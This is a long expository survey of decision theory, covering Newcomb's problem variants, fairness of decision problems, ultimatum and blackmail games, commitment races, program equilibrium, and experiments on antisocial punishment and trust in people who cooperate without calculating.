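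An agent with enough self-control could avoid the loss by using only a small part of her computing power and settling on one box before she simulates the predictor. This suggests that a better decision theory might handle the problem, which is a reason not to exclude the problem as unfair. The procedures also matter less if the problem is repeated many times and the predictor can learn from the agent's record, because he can forecast her choice without following her reasoning. But nobody in these discussions has a definition of fairness that settles the case where the agent faces the problem only once.

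### Newcomb's Revenge and its mirror image

If no definition of fairness is satisfactory, one alternative is to admit every problem and give each a weight. A theory's score is then its weighted average payoff across all problems. The weights are difficult to justify.

The symmetry argument for fair problems relies on such weights. It pairs two tricksters who reward opposite answers to Newcomb's problem. One rewards two-boxing, as in the case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*. In that case, a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem.

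The mirror-image case rewards one-boxers, and *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* calls it Newcomb's Apology. Everyone should take both boxes in either case. With perfect predictors, the payoffs are as follows.

| | FDT agent | CDT agent | FDT agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $999,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | −$1,000,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

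If the weights of the three problems are n, r and a, the FDT agent's average lead is

999,000n − 1,000,000r + 1,000,000a.

The post argues that r and a should be equal, in which case the last two terms cancel and the FDT agent leads by 999,000n. It treats direct prizes for following CDT or FDT the same way.

Unequal weights can reverse the result. Suppose that in ten encounters an agent meets Newcomb's problem twice, the Revenge five times and the Apology three times. The FDT agent gains $1,998,000 over the CDT agent in the two Newcomb problems but loses a net $2,000,000 in the other eight, so she finishes $2,000 behind. Two problems can have mirror-image descriptions without being equally common. Schwarz says that without more information about the world, nobody can tell whether it is better to be disposed to one-box or to two-box.

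The gains in Skalse's two cases cancel in the same way if the cases have equal weight. When the boxes depend on FDT, a CDT agent gets $1,000 more than an FDT agent. When they depend on CDT and CDT permits only one box, an FDT agent that knows the permitted box gets $1,000 more than a CDT agent. But anyone who filled boxes to exploit people would probably consult the theory that most people follow, so the weight of the problems aimed at a theory might grow with its popularity.

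The post's more specific objection to the Revenge is that it requires deception. The demon simulates an FDT agent to learn what she would do in Newcomb's problem, and the simulated agent believes she is facing the original problem. If she knew that the result would be used in the Revenge, she would take both boxes, and the real agent would get $1,001,000.

One participant in the discussion shows that if an FDT agent knows that both problems exist, her choice in one of them must depend on how likely she thinks each is. The example has a small Newcomb problem, with prizes of $1 and $1,000, and a version of the Revenge with prizes of $1 million and $1 billion. When the agent seems to be facing the small problem, she might instead be the simulation that determines the contents of the large box in the Revenge. One-boxing gains her real self $999 if the small problem is real, and two-boxing gains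 her $1 billion if she is being simulated for the Revenge. She should therefore take both boxes unless she thinks the Revenge is about a million times less likely than the small problem.

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) also imagines a predictor who rewards people for being two-boxers, and argues that Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way, because the money depends on the agent's judgement about a decision problem. But the two cases differ under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of fairness, because Newcomb's predictor responds to what the agent will do in the problem at hand, while the predictor who rewards two-boxers responds to what she would do in another one.

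That difference alone does not show that the Revenge deserves little weight, since people are often rewarded in one situation for how they would behave in another. For example, a landlord may prefer a tenant known for returning lost wallets. A commenter on Schwarz's post uses examples of this kind to defend one-boxing, arguing that people constantly judge others' character to decide whom to trust, and that trustworthy people do better as a result, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare.

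Schwarz agrees that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about things like money, pleasure or time in prison. But people also care about others, their integrity and their reputation, so many apparent examples may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. Someone who returns a wallet because she wants its owner to have it back is doing what she prefers, and CDT would also recommend returning it.

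## Dividing ten dollars and refusing blackmail

Skalse's boxes look contrived, because someone has to consult a decision theory to fill them in a way that makes that theory fail. Bargaining can make any way of deciding fail without such a setup, because how much each side should demand depends on how much the other will concede. The forum post *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* shows this with a small game. LDT is logical decision theory, the family of theories that includes FDT.

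In what the post calls the symmetrical ultimatum game, two players each name a whole number of dollars, with a minimum of $1. If the numbers add up to $10 or less, each player gets the amount they named. Otherwise, both get nothing. Neither hears the other's number before choosing, but a player may be able to predict it.

An LDT agent who meets a CDT agent names $9, because she predicts that he will settle for the remaining $1. If she meets a copy of herself, she averages $5 at most, since the copies do equally well and share no more than $10. If her opponent is a rock with "$9" painted on it, which counts as naming $9, she gets nothing by naming more than $1. She therefore names $1 and the rock gets $9, which is more than another LDT agent could get against her.

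### Why every agent loses to some rival

The post extends this result to any agent X by asking what she does when she meets the $9 rock.

- Suppose she always names $1. In a game against X, the rock then gets $9 every time. X herself, playing against a copy, averages at most $5.
- Suppose she sometimes names more than $1. In a game against the $9 rock, she gets $1 when she names $1 and nothing otherwise, so she averages less than $1. A rock marked $1 would get $1 every time.

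Every agent fits one of these descriptions, so no agent does at least as well as every rival in every game. The proof works even if X cannot tell whom she is facing. For example, an agent who always names $5 gets nothing from the $9 rock. X does at least $4 worse than her rival if she always gives in to the rock, but at most $1 worse if she sometimes refuses.

One commenter objected that a rational agent has to do as well as anyone else would in her place, not as well as her opponent, and pointed out that the $9 rock gets nothing against another $9 rock. The proof meets this standard because it always compares X with a substitute who faces the same opponent, so when the opponent is the $9 rock, it compares X with the $1 rock.

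Another commenter saw nothing new in the result, because for any procedure that a computer can run, someone can construct an environment that predicts its output and reacts as harmfully as possible. The post's author agrees that the theorem is of this general kind, but thinks it corrects the common belief that an LDT agent can never regret her theory. People who believe this assume that she can behave like whichever agent the environment favours.

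### Why an agent cannot turn herself into the rock

Imitating a rock fails in this game because the opponent can take the imitation into account. Suppose an LDT agent resolves always to name $9, or builds a robot that does so. If her opponent is also an LDT agent and can tell what she did, he will name more than $1, and both will get nothing. He refuses to settle for $1 because, if he gave in to this tactic, everyone who could predict him would use it, and he would get $1 in every game. This reason doesn't apply when he faces a rock that nobody put there to exploit him.

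Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, likewise distinguishes a robot that someone designed to hold out for $9 from a natural feature of the environment. A farmer should not refuse to harvest a field because it yields unfairly little grain. The field would yield the same amount whatever farmers were willing to accept, whereas the robot's designer chose its demand with other players' willingness to accept it in mind.

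A commenter on the post argues that this makes the game unfair by the definition FDT's defenders use, because two players who both name $9 can get different amounts depending on how they chose that number. The post's author replies that an LDT agent who creates unfair problems for others should not get credit for winning only the fair ones. The author compares this to calling a hare the best racer in a tortoise-only race because it can beat all the tortoises.

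The author suggests restricting the agents as well as the problems, admitting an agent only if playing against her is a fair problem. The proof then applies to every agent who remains. Suppose X names $1 whenever she predicts that her opponent will name $9, whatever his reasons. A game against her is fair because its outcome depends only on her opponent's choice and her prediction of it. The $9 rock still does better in this game than X would in its place. The objection therefore protects only agents who consider how their opponents arrived at their demands.

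Another objection is that a rock has no preferences, so it gains nothing from getting $9 and can't be more rational than anyone. And if a person wrote the number and will collect the money, the game is against that person. This is a fair criticism of the post's claim that the rock is "more rational" than an LDT agent. It weakens the proof less, because a stubborn person who has always named $9 out of habit could replace the rock, and she would want the money. However, her opponent would have to believe that she had not acquired the habit to win concessions.

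### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

In the ordinary ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A CDT or EDT agent who is offered $1 accepts it, because $1 is better than nothing. An LDT agent also considers that the proposer may have predicted her answer before making the offer. If she rejects anything below $9, a CDT proposer who can predict this will offer $9.

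Two LDT agents cannot both win this way. Yudkowsky notes that nobody has formally derived what they should do, but suggests a policy for a responder who thinks $5 each is fair. Rejecting every lower offer would be too strict, because both players would get nothing if the proposer sincerely thought the fair share was $4.99. Accepting every offer would be too lenient, because a proposer who predicted this would offer $1.

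Yudkowsky's solution is to accept an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. If the responder accepts with probability p, a proposer who tries to keep $9 gets 9p on average. This is less than the $5 he would get from an even split if p is below 5/9. For an offer of q dollars below $5, Yudkowsky suggests accepting with probability

p = (5 / (10 − q))^1.01.

The exponent is slightly above 1 so that the proposer does a little worse as his offers get lower. The table compares this policy with how often people accepted each offer in an experiment that Yudkowsky cites.

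| Proposer tries to keep | Acceptance under the formula | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Acceptance by people | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 | 20% | $1.80 |

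People refuse low offers much more often than the formula requires. Yudkowsky suggests that this may make sense if some responders are unusually lenient. Suppose one in fourteen responders accepts a $3 offer 90% of the time, and the rest accept it 70% of the time. A proposer who doesn't know which kind he is facing then averages $5 by trying to keep $7. If lenient responders were any more common, he would earn more by offering $3 than by splitting evenly, so the others would have to refuse more often to deter him.

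Other experiments suggest that people also consider whether the proposer had a choice. They accept $2 much more readily if they know that the experimenter didn't allow a higher offer. Refusing could not have led such a proposer to offer more, so he is like the field of grain.

The same policy works in the symmetrical game. An agent who expects her opponent to name $9 can name $1 about 55% of the time and a higher number otherwise. An opponent who chooses his demand by predicting what she will do then does better by naming $5 than $9. But a real rock's demand stays at $9 whatever she does, so she gets 55 cents on average instead of $1, without deterring anyone.

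If she can't tell real rocks from people who respond to her policy, the right choice depends on the proportion of rocks, r. If she always gives in, she gets $1 from everyone, because the people will demand $9 too. If she uses the formula, she averages $0.55 from the rocks and $5 from the people, or 0.55r + 5(1 − r) overall. This is more than $1 when r is below about 90%, so refusing occasionally is a good policy unless nearly all her opponents are rocks.

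A commenter thought that random refusal answered the post's argument, since a rock made to exploit an agent who refuses at random would average slightly less than $5. The commenter is right about the rock's average, but the post's author replies that the general proof already covers this case, because an agent who sometimes refuses the $9 rock does worse against it than the $1 rock does.

### Armed robbery

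A person who refuses a threat can lose much more than a few dollars. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a case named after Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied the strategy of conflict. An armed man breaks into a house far from the nearest town and threatens to start shooting the owner's children unless the owner opens a safe full of gold. If the owner opens the safe, the man may kill the whole family so that they cannot identify him. If the owner refuses, the man may shoot a child to prove that he is serious.

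The owner then takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time. He tells the man that because he loves his children, he wants the man to kill them. Threats no longer influence the owner, so the man gains nothing by carrying them out, and his best option is to flee before the police come. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational.

The drug protects the family only if the man can see its effects and adjusts to them. If he is like the rock and would have started shooting whatever the owner did, taking the drug only loses the owner his chance to buy him off.

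The owner's acts under the drug may be irrational even though taking it was not. David Gauthier held that an act is rational if it comes from the disposition that the agent could expect to be best to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, objects that a person may have done well to become someone who ignores threats, but still act irrationally in ignoring one when he knows that the result will be disastrous. Parfit adds that if people do better by believing Gauthier's theory, this gives them a practical reason to believe it but is no evidence that it is true.

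### Mechanical blackmail

FDT, by contrast, treats refusal itself as rational, so its followers need no drug. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmailer whose secret information would cost both him and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. He has written a program that will publish the information unless she sends him $1,000 within 24 hours, and he can't stop it once he starts it. He doesn't want to lose $1,000,000, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay. The program then notifies her by letter.

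A CDT or EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because she would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so he starts the program. Both agents would have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse, which an FDT agent doesn't need. She reasons that if her decision procedure outputs "pay", she will probably receive the letter and lose $1,000, and if it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer will predict this and leave her alone. She therefore refuses, and a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends her the letter.

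If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, let e be the probability that he blackmails someone who would refuse. Refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average, and paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better only if e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of 0.09%, where refusing costs $900 on average. They also say that the agent should pay if the error rate is 0.011%, but this appears to be a slip for 0.11%, because refusing would cost only $110 at the printed rate and $1,100 at 0.11%.

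When the error rate is 0.09%, the FDT agent refuses even after she receives the letter, although she then knows that the blackmailer has predicted wrongly. She loses $1,000,000 that she could have kept by paying $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by arguing that people who refuse lose less on average. Parfit's objection applies directly, because the agent knows that refusing will be disastrous for her.

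Refusing is also costly against a blackmailer who does not predict. If he sends the letter to everyone, people who refuse lose $1,000,000 and people who pay lose $1,000. An FDT agent who knows this will pay, since her policy does not affect whether she gets the letter. But she may not know what kind of blackmailer she faces. If he is either a perfect predictor or someone who blackmails everybody, then by the same arithmetic as before, she should refuse only if the chance that he blackmails everybody is below one in a thousand.

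Such a blackmailer would be rare in this story, because he loses $1,000,000 himself whenever a victim refuses. He would profit only if more than 99.9% of his victims paid. A blackmailer with less to lose could be less careful. If publication cost him only $100, he would profit as long as more than 1 in 11 victims paid, so a few people who always refused would not deter him.

Refusing some of the time would again be much cheaper than always refusing. Suppose the agent pays with probability 99.8%. In the original story, the blackmailer can expect to gain $998 from her payments but lose $2,000 from publication, so he has no reason to target her. If she meets someone who blackmails everybody, she loses about $3,000 on average instead of $1,000,000. But to choose the probability, she needs to know how much publication would cost the blackmailer.

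The forum post *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) questions whether refusing to give in to threats deters even people who respond to incentives. It quotes an argument by Yudkowsky about a prisoner's dilemma in which either player can also press a third button, "Nuke", which leaves both with −100. A player could threaten to press it unless the other cooperates, and then defect. Threatening a rock that always defects would be pointless, so Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should be as unresponsive to threats as a rock, but still respond to offers that benefit both sides.

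The post replies that a threatener with many victims might have good reason to nuke the occasional rock, to show the others that turning into a rock will not protect them. He would then carry out his threat against anyone who failed to cooperate, even a rock that could never have given in. Yudkowsky had allowed an exception for agents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. The post gives such an agent an ordinary selfish motive, which makes the exception harder to dismiss.

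### When both sides commit first

The victim of a threat wants to be someone who refuses, so that she won't be threatened. The threatener likewise wants to be someone who carries out threats, so that his victim won't refuse. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that advanced AI systems could end up in conflict for this reason, even though conflict is bad for both sides.

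The ten-dollar game shows how this can happen. Suppose each player commits to a number before learning anything about the other's commitment, and c is the probability that the other player will give in to a demand for $9. Demanding $9 then earns 9c dollars on average. If a player could instead be certain of getting $5 from an even split, demanding $9 is better when c is above 5/9. If both players believe c is that high, both will demand $9 and get nothing. Each may have good evidence for the belief, having met many people who gave in.

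A player could avoid the collision by waiting to find out what the other has demanded. But if others can predict that she will wait and then take whatever is left, they will demand $9 and leave her $1. So each player has a reason not to let her choice depend on the other's.

Random refusal discourages excessive demands only if other people take it into account. A similar policy, which the essay calls the Fair Policy, is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones more often the more unfair they are. This would prevent conflict if almost everyone adopted it, or if each agent could count on the others to choose their policies in response to hers. According to the essay, both conditions are doubtful. An agent who follows the policy doesn't adjust it to other people's demands, because that would let them exploit her, and they may refuse to adjust to hers for the same reason.

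Following the same decision theory would not guarantee agreement either. Two FDT agents might describe the situation differently, rely on different evidence about each other or make different approximations. Neither could then assume, as she could with an exact copy, that the other's decision would match her own.

Some LDT agents are "updateless", meaning they act on the plan they would have chosen before learning anything. An updateless agent can avoid merely hasty commitments, because her plan can allow for new arguments and circumstances. But she also avoids using information that would weaken her bargaining position, including what the other side has demanded. When two such agents meet, they are in effect playing Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. How much risk each one takes depends on what she expected of the other beforehand,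 and those expectations may be wrong.

The essay also examines a proposal by Yudkowsky for limiting the damage when two sides disagree about what is fair. Each side makes a series of further offers instead of fighting over a rejected one. Each offer is worse for the side making it and very slightly worse for the other side, and the offers continue until the two series meet. Neither side gains by starting with a larger demand. But one side may still refuse to take part if it thinks the other would otherwise back down. It may also worry that the other will demand more once it knows the worst conflict has been ruled out. The other side could promise not to, but it would have to prove how it would have behaved if the first side had stayed out.

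### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program's commitments are sometimes visible in its code. In an example by the economist Preston McAfee, a program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so two copies cooperate. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that even a CDT agent has reason to use such a program, because the other program reads its code and responds, so the choice of program has an ordinary causal effect on the other player's move.

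McAfee's program is brittle, since a trivial difference between two versions would make them defect against each other. A more flexible program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Commenters on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* note that, with enough computing power, two FairBots cooperate even if they use different programming languages, and that no opponent can exploit a FairBot. But a FairBot will defect against a program that would cooperate but is too complicated for it to predict.

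Wärneryd (2009) proves in *Observable Strategies* that no game can let players see each other's entire strategies and respond to them in every possible way. Suppose there were a complete list of strategies, each specifying a response to every strategy on the list. Now define a new strategy that, against each strategy s, does something different from what s does against itself. The new strategy differs from each listed s in how it responds to s, so the list was not complete. Games between programs avoid this contradiction because they include only strategies that someone can write as code.

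Wärneryd instead lets players see only which of several groups an opponent's strategy belongs to. This can be enough for cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma, because a conditional cooperator needs to know only how the opponent would treat a cooperator. It doesn't need to recognise exact copies of itself, as McAfee's program does.

However, this kind of transparency does not determine how the players divide the gains. Wärneryd shows that, with suitable groups, almost any division can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets more than the minimum the other could force on them. In the ten-dollar game, an $8–$2 split could be as stable as an even one, much as the folk theorem allows unfair bargains in repeated games.

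Wärneryd also doubts that people evolved to reveal their strategies reliably. If all conditional cooperators had green beards, for example, someone who grew a green beard and always defected would do better than they do. An LDT agent who gives in only to natural rocks has a similar problem, because she gives other people a reason to imitate them.

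## Experiments in which people punish cooperation or distrust calculation

Predictors and blackmailers in thought experiments can punish whatever their inventor chooses. Experiments with real money give some idea of what people actually punish. Some test how group members treat those who contribute to a common project, and others test whether people trust someone less for weighing the costs before doing good.

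### A round of the public-goods game

In a public-goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a project that benefits everyone. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) used groups of four. Each member starts a round with 20 tokens, and every token put into the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A contributor loses 0.6 tokens on each token she gives, although the group as a whole gains 0.6. Each member ends the round with 20 tokens if everyone keeps everything, and with 0.4 × 80 = 32 if everyone gives everything.

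The members then see what the others gave, and each can spend up to 10 tokens on punishing each of the others. Every token spent takes 3 tokens from the person punished. They all decide at the same time, and nobody learns who punished whom.

Suppose three members each give 20 tokens and the fourth gives nothing. The project pays all four members 0.4 × 60 = 24 tokens each, so each contributor has 24 and the free rider has 44. If each contributor then spends 3 tokens on punishing the free rider, she loses 27 and ends with 17, while each contributor ends with 21. She would have earned 32 by contributing everything.

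### Where high contributors were punished too

Herrmann and colleagues ran the game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities. The students were similar in age and social background and played for real money. Groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The table shows average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in seven of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
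|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in all 16 cities punished group members who gave less than they did, and the amounts varied little between cities. Antisocial punishment, Herrmann and colleagues' term for punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more, varied much more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some other cities students punished these members as harshly as they punished free riders. Average contributions were lower in cities where antisocial punishment was more common, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five.

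Average earnings per round in the richest and poorest cities differed by more than 250 percentage points. Differences in contributions explain little of this gap. If every member of a group contributes c tokens, each earns 20 + 0.6c tokens before punishment, which is 30.8 at Boston's average contribution and 23.4 at Athens's. Most of the gap must therefore come from the tokens that students spent on punishing others and lost when they were punished.

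Revenge is one likely motive. Students who had lost more to punishment in one round punished more antisocially in the next. They did not know who had punished them, but high contributors were the most likely to have done it. Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that some students resented people who made them look selfish, wanted to finish ahead of the others, or disliked anyone who stood out. Some may have punished generous members to make them give more.

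Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where the rule of law was weaker and where people were readier to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations, and the direction of causation is uncertain. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* (2024), the experimenters varied how many players cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, and more cooperation led to more antisocial punishment. Across cities the pattern is the reverse, with more antisocial punishment where cooperation is lower. The paper explains the difference by suggesting that low cooperation may result from antisocial punishment rather than cause it.

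The harm from antisocial punishment also depends on how contributions determine the group's payoff. *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas* (Fatas and Mateu, 2015) found, as Herrmann and colleagues had, that antisocial punishment reduced cooperation in the standard game in Southern Europe. But when the smallest contribution determined what the whole group received, participants punished less, and the option to punish raised contributions substantially.

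### The contribution that earns the most

A player who cares only about earning tokens has to know what her group punishes. Suppose the other three members give 10 tokens each. They may punish nobody, or each may spend 2 tokens to punish anyone who gives less than 10, or anyone who gives more. Each token spent on punishment takes 3 tokens from the person punished, so the fine is 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 tokens. The table shows what she earns in each case.

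| She gives | Nobody punishes | They punish those who give less | They punish those who give more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 14 | 32 |
| 10 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |

She should give 10 tokens to the group that punishes low contributors and nothing to either of the others. If the other members gave 20 each and fined anyone who gave less, she would do best to give 20 as well. Each token she contributes costs her 0.6 tokens, and each token the others spend on punishing her costs her 3, so giving one more is worthwhile only if it reduces their spending on punishing her by more than 0.2 tokens.

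Her difficulty, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, is that she must make her first contribution before she has seen how the group behaves. She can adjust later, because each fine applies to only one round. All of this punishment responds to acts, so the game is a fair problem, and a follower of any of the main decision theories can do well in it if she has accurate beliefs about her group.

A decision-maker cannot assume that a group punishes whatever harms it. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) describes a version of the game in which contributions reduce the group's total earnings. Members still punished low contributors more than high ones, even though the group earned more when members kept their money. In one pair of treatments, average contributions were 5.6 units a round with punishment and 1.6 without it. In another pair, they were 3.4 with punishment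 and 0.7 without it.

### Why checking the cost can lose someone's trust

People may also respond to how someone decides. Hoffman and colleagues model this with the envelope game. In each round, a helper receives a sealed envelope stating how much she would gain by defecting instead of helping. She chooses whether to open it, and then whether to help. Her partner sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

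The following numbers satisfy the model's assumptions. Helping gives the helper and the partner 1 point each. If the helper defects, the partner always loses 20 points, while the helper gains 2 points in nine rounds out of ten and 30 in the other. If the partner wants to continue, there is another round with probability 0.9, so a relationship that neither player ends lasts ten rounds on average.

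A helper who opens the envelope and finds 30 has a reason to defect, because continuing to help is worth only 10 points in all. If she helps only when the temptation is small, her partner gets an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 points a round and would be better off leaving. If the partner leaves as soon as she opens an envelope, she earns 10 points by never looking, compared with an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8 by giving up the relationship and taking the amount in the envelope. She therefore does best to help without looking, and her partner does well to stay.

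More generally, let a be what the helper gains by helping, w the probability of another round, p the probability of a small temptation, and c_S and c_L the gains from defecting when the temptation is small or large. Helping without looking is an equilibrium if

a / (1 − w) ≥ p × c_S + (1 − p) × c_L.

Helping after looking requires a / (1 − w) ≥ c_L. This is harder to satisfy than the condition for helping without looking, which depends only on the average temptation, because a helper who looks must be willing to resist even the largest one.

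Her partner objects to calculation only when it could lead her to defect and he would lose more from her defections than he gains from her help. If the large temptation were 8 points instead of 30, a helper who looked would still help, so her partner would have no reason to care whether she had looked. If he lost only 5 points when she defected, even a helper who gave in to large temptations would bring him 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 points a round, so he would stay. The kind of calculation also matters. Hoffman and colleagues say that voters want a politician to consider the likely deaths before starting a war, but not the effect on his chances of re-election.

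The model has another equilibrium, in which the helper always defects and the partner always leaves. When Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations that learn or evolve, some settled on this equilibrium and others on helping without looking, depending on the payoffs and the starting mix. When the rewards of a lasting relationship outweighed even the largest temptation, helpers who looked could survive alongside those who didn't. Not looking is therefore not always the best procedure, just as cooperating is not always the best move.

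The model also assumes that nobody can look secretly. With the payoffs above, a helper who could do so would help until the large temptation came and then take it. She would earn (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30) / (1 − 0.81), or about 20.5 points, instead of 10, and her partner would lose about 5.8. Hoffman and colleagues think the assumption is realistic in at least some settings, because people give themselves away by asking questions or taking longer to answer.

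### Experiments on uncalculating help

*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments with two economic games. In one, participants could choose whether to find out exactly what cooperating would cost them. In the other, the experimenters measured how long participants spent considering the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they decided. Observers trusted these people more than those who cooperated after calculating, and the uncalculating cooperators were in fact more trustworthy.

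An attempt to replicate Jordan and colleagues' work failed, according to FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The attempt was part of *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, in which Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments from the same journal. They planned their samples to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect two-thirds the size of the original, and 14 of the 26 results replicated.

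The failure is a good reason to be less confident, but it doesn't refute everything in the original paper. Holzmeister and colleagues tested only one result from each paper and warn that the outcome may not apply to that paper's other results. Jordan and colleagues reported that being observed changes how people decide, that observers trust people who do not calculate, and that this trust is justified, and any of these findings could be true without the others.

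Some older evidence supports the second finding. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people read about someone returning a lost wallet and thought better of the person for not hesitating. They also cite evidence that people judge someone more harshly the longer she considers trading away something sacred, even if she finally refuses.

### Trust in people who refuse a sacrifice

Psychologists have run more experiments on the related question of whether people trust someone who refuses to weigh one life against several. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a man pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Participants read the answer of someone who either would not push, on the grounds that killing is wrong even if it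 has good consequences, or would push, on the grounds that it is better to save five lives than one.

Participants then played a trust game with that person. They could send their partner any part of 30 cents. The experimenters multiplied the amount sent, and the partner decided how much to return. In the first version with real payments, which had 144 participants, people sent 59% of their money to a partner who refused the sacrifice and 40% to one who accepted it. The difference was 0.46 standard deviations, and it was 0.31 in a larger replication.

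FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists a successful replication from 2017. But the preference does not extend to every dilemma, so people do not simply reward anyone who follows a rule against killing. When the man could save the five by diverting the trolley onto a track with one worker, participants in Everett and colleagues' experiments sent similar amounts to both kinds of partner. In another dilemma, a trapped soldier begs his commander not to leave him to be tortured to death. Participants sent 64% of their money to a partner who would kill the soldier to spare him the torture and 51% to one who would not, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

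Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, propose instead that people trust those who agree with them. Their 930 participants considered versions of a dilemma about a gas leak in a military hospital, in which a doctor can protect a group of patients by letting the gas harm one soldier. In each trust game, participants had 10 credits, worth a cent each, and the experimenters tripled whatever they sent to their partner. Participants who favoured the sacrifice sent about 2.7 more credits to partners who agreed with them than to partners who disagreed, and the difference was about 1.5 credits for participants who opposed it.

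With differences of this size, someone who favours the sacrifice receives more trust overall if more than about 36% of the people she meets agree with her. Most of these participants did agree, so partners who favoured the sacrifice received more trust overall. The main study used a single basic dilemma and excluded a third of the original 1,400 participants, mostly because they failed a comprehension check that may have been confusing. But the results were much the same with everyone included, and a pilot study found the same preference for agreement in the footbridge dilemma. Everett and colleagues had found this preference in the footbridge case only among participants who rejected the sacrifice. Those who accepted it generally trusted both kinds of partner equally.

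### Do observers care about the procedure or what it predicts?

These experiments make it plausible that people respond to how others decide, but the responses are not symmetrical. In the envelope game, a helper can lose trust by checking her own costs, and there is no equilibrium in which she gains trust by checking. People who calculate may have other advantages. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* (2021) reports that observers see those who refuse a sacrifice as warm and those who accept it as competent, so someone hiring an auditor might prefer a person who accepts it. The cancellation argument for fair problems requires the rewards for opposite procedures to be equal, and nothing guarantees that they will be.

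It is harder to tell whether observers care about the procedure itself. In *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, a discussion published by Edge, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asks Molly Crockett whether people like those who follow moral rules or those who are trustworthy. Crockett answers that people can't see what others are thinking, so they use others' judgements to infer how far to trust them. On this account, observers care about rule-following only as evidence of trustworthiness.

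The same is true of the envelope game. The partner gains or loses only from what the helper does, so if he could foresee whether she would defect, he would have no reason to care whether she looked in the envelope. The trust game also gives people a reason to forecast, since what they get back depends on what their partner does next. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by telling observers exactly what each person will do later and seeing whether they still pay more to the one who did not calculate.

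Some of Everett and colleagues' results suggest that people may respond to both. In the soldier's dilemma, participants rated the partner who refused to kill as more moral but sent more money to the other one, so people don't always place more trust in the person they consider more moral. In another experiment, partners who accepted the footbridge sacrifice also said they had found the decision either very easy or very difficult. Participants thought better of partners who had found it difficult, which suggests that the way a partner decided affected their opinion of her, but it made no significant difference to how much money they sent.

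If observers only want to predict behaviour, they may reward acts that do no good in themselves. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) models people who first decide whether to contribute to a joint project and later whether to repay someone's trust. Observers use the contribution to predict the repayment. The project's benefit does not affect which patterns of behaviour are stable, so the results hold even for a display of loyalty that requires sacrifice and helps nobody.

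People can also be wrong when they predict someone's behavior from how that person makes decisions. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) used a version of the footbridge dilemma with a trapdoor instead of a push. According to their *Correction* (2019), participants in a trust game sent 69.2% of their money to partners who had refused to sacrifice one person to save others, and 57.7% to partners who had accepted the sacrifice. But the partners who refused were not more trustworthy in the game.

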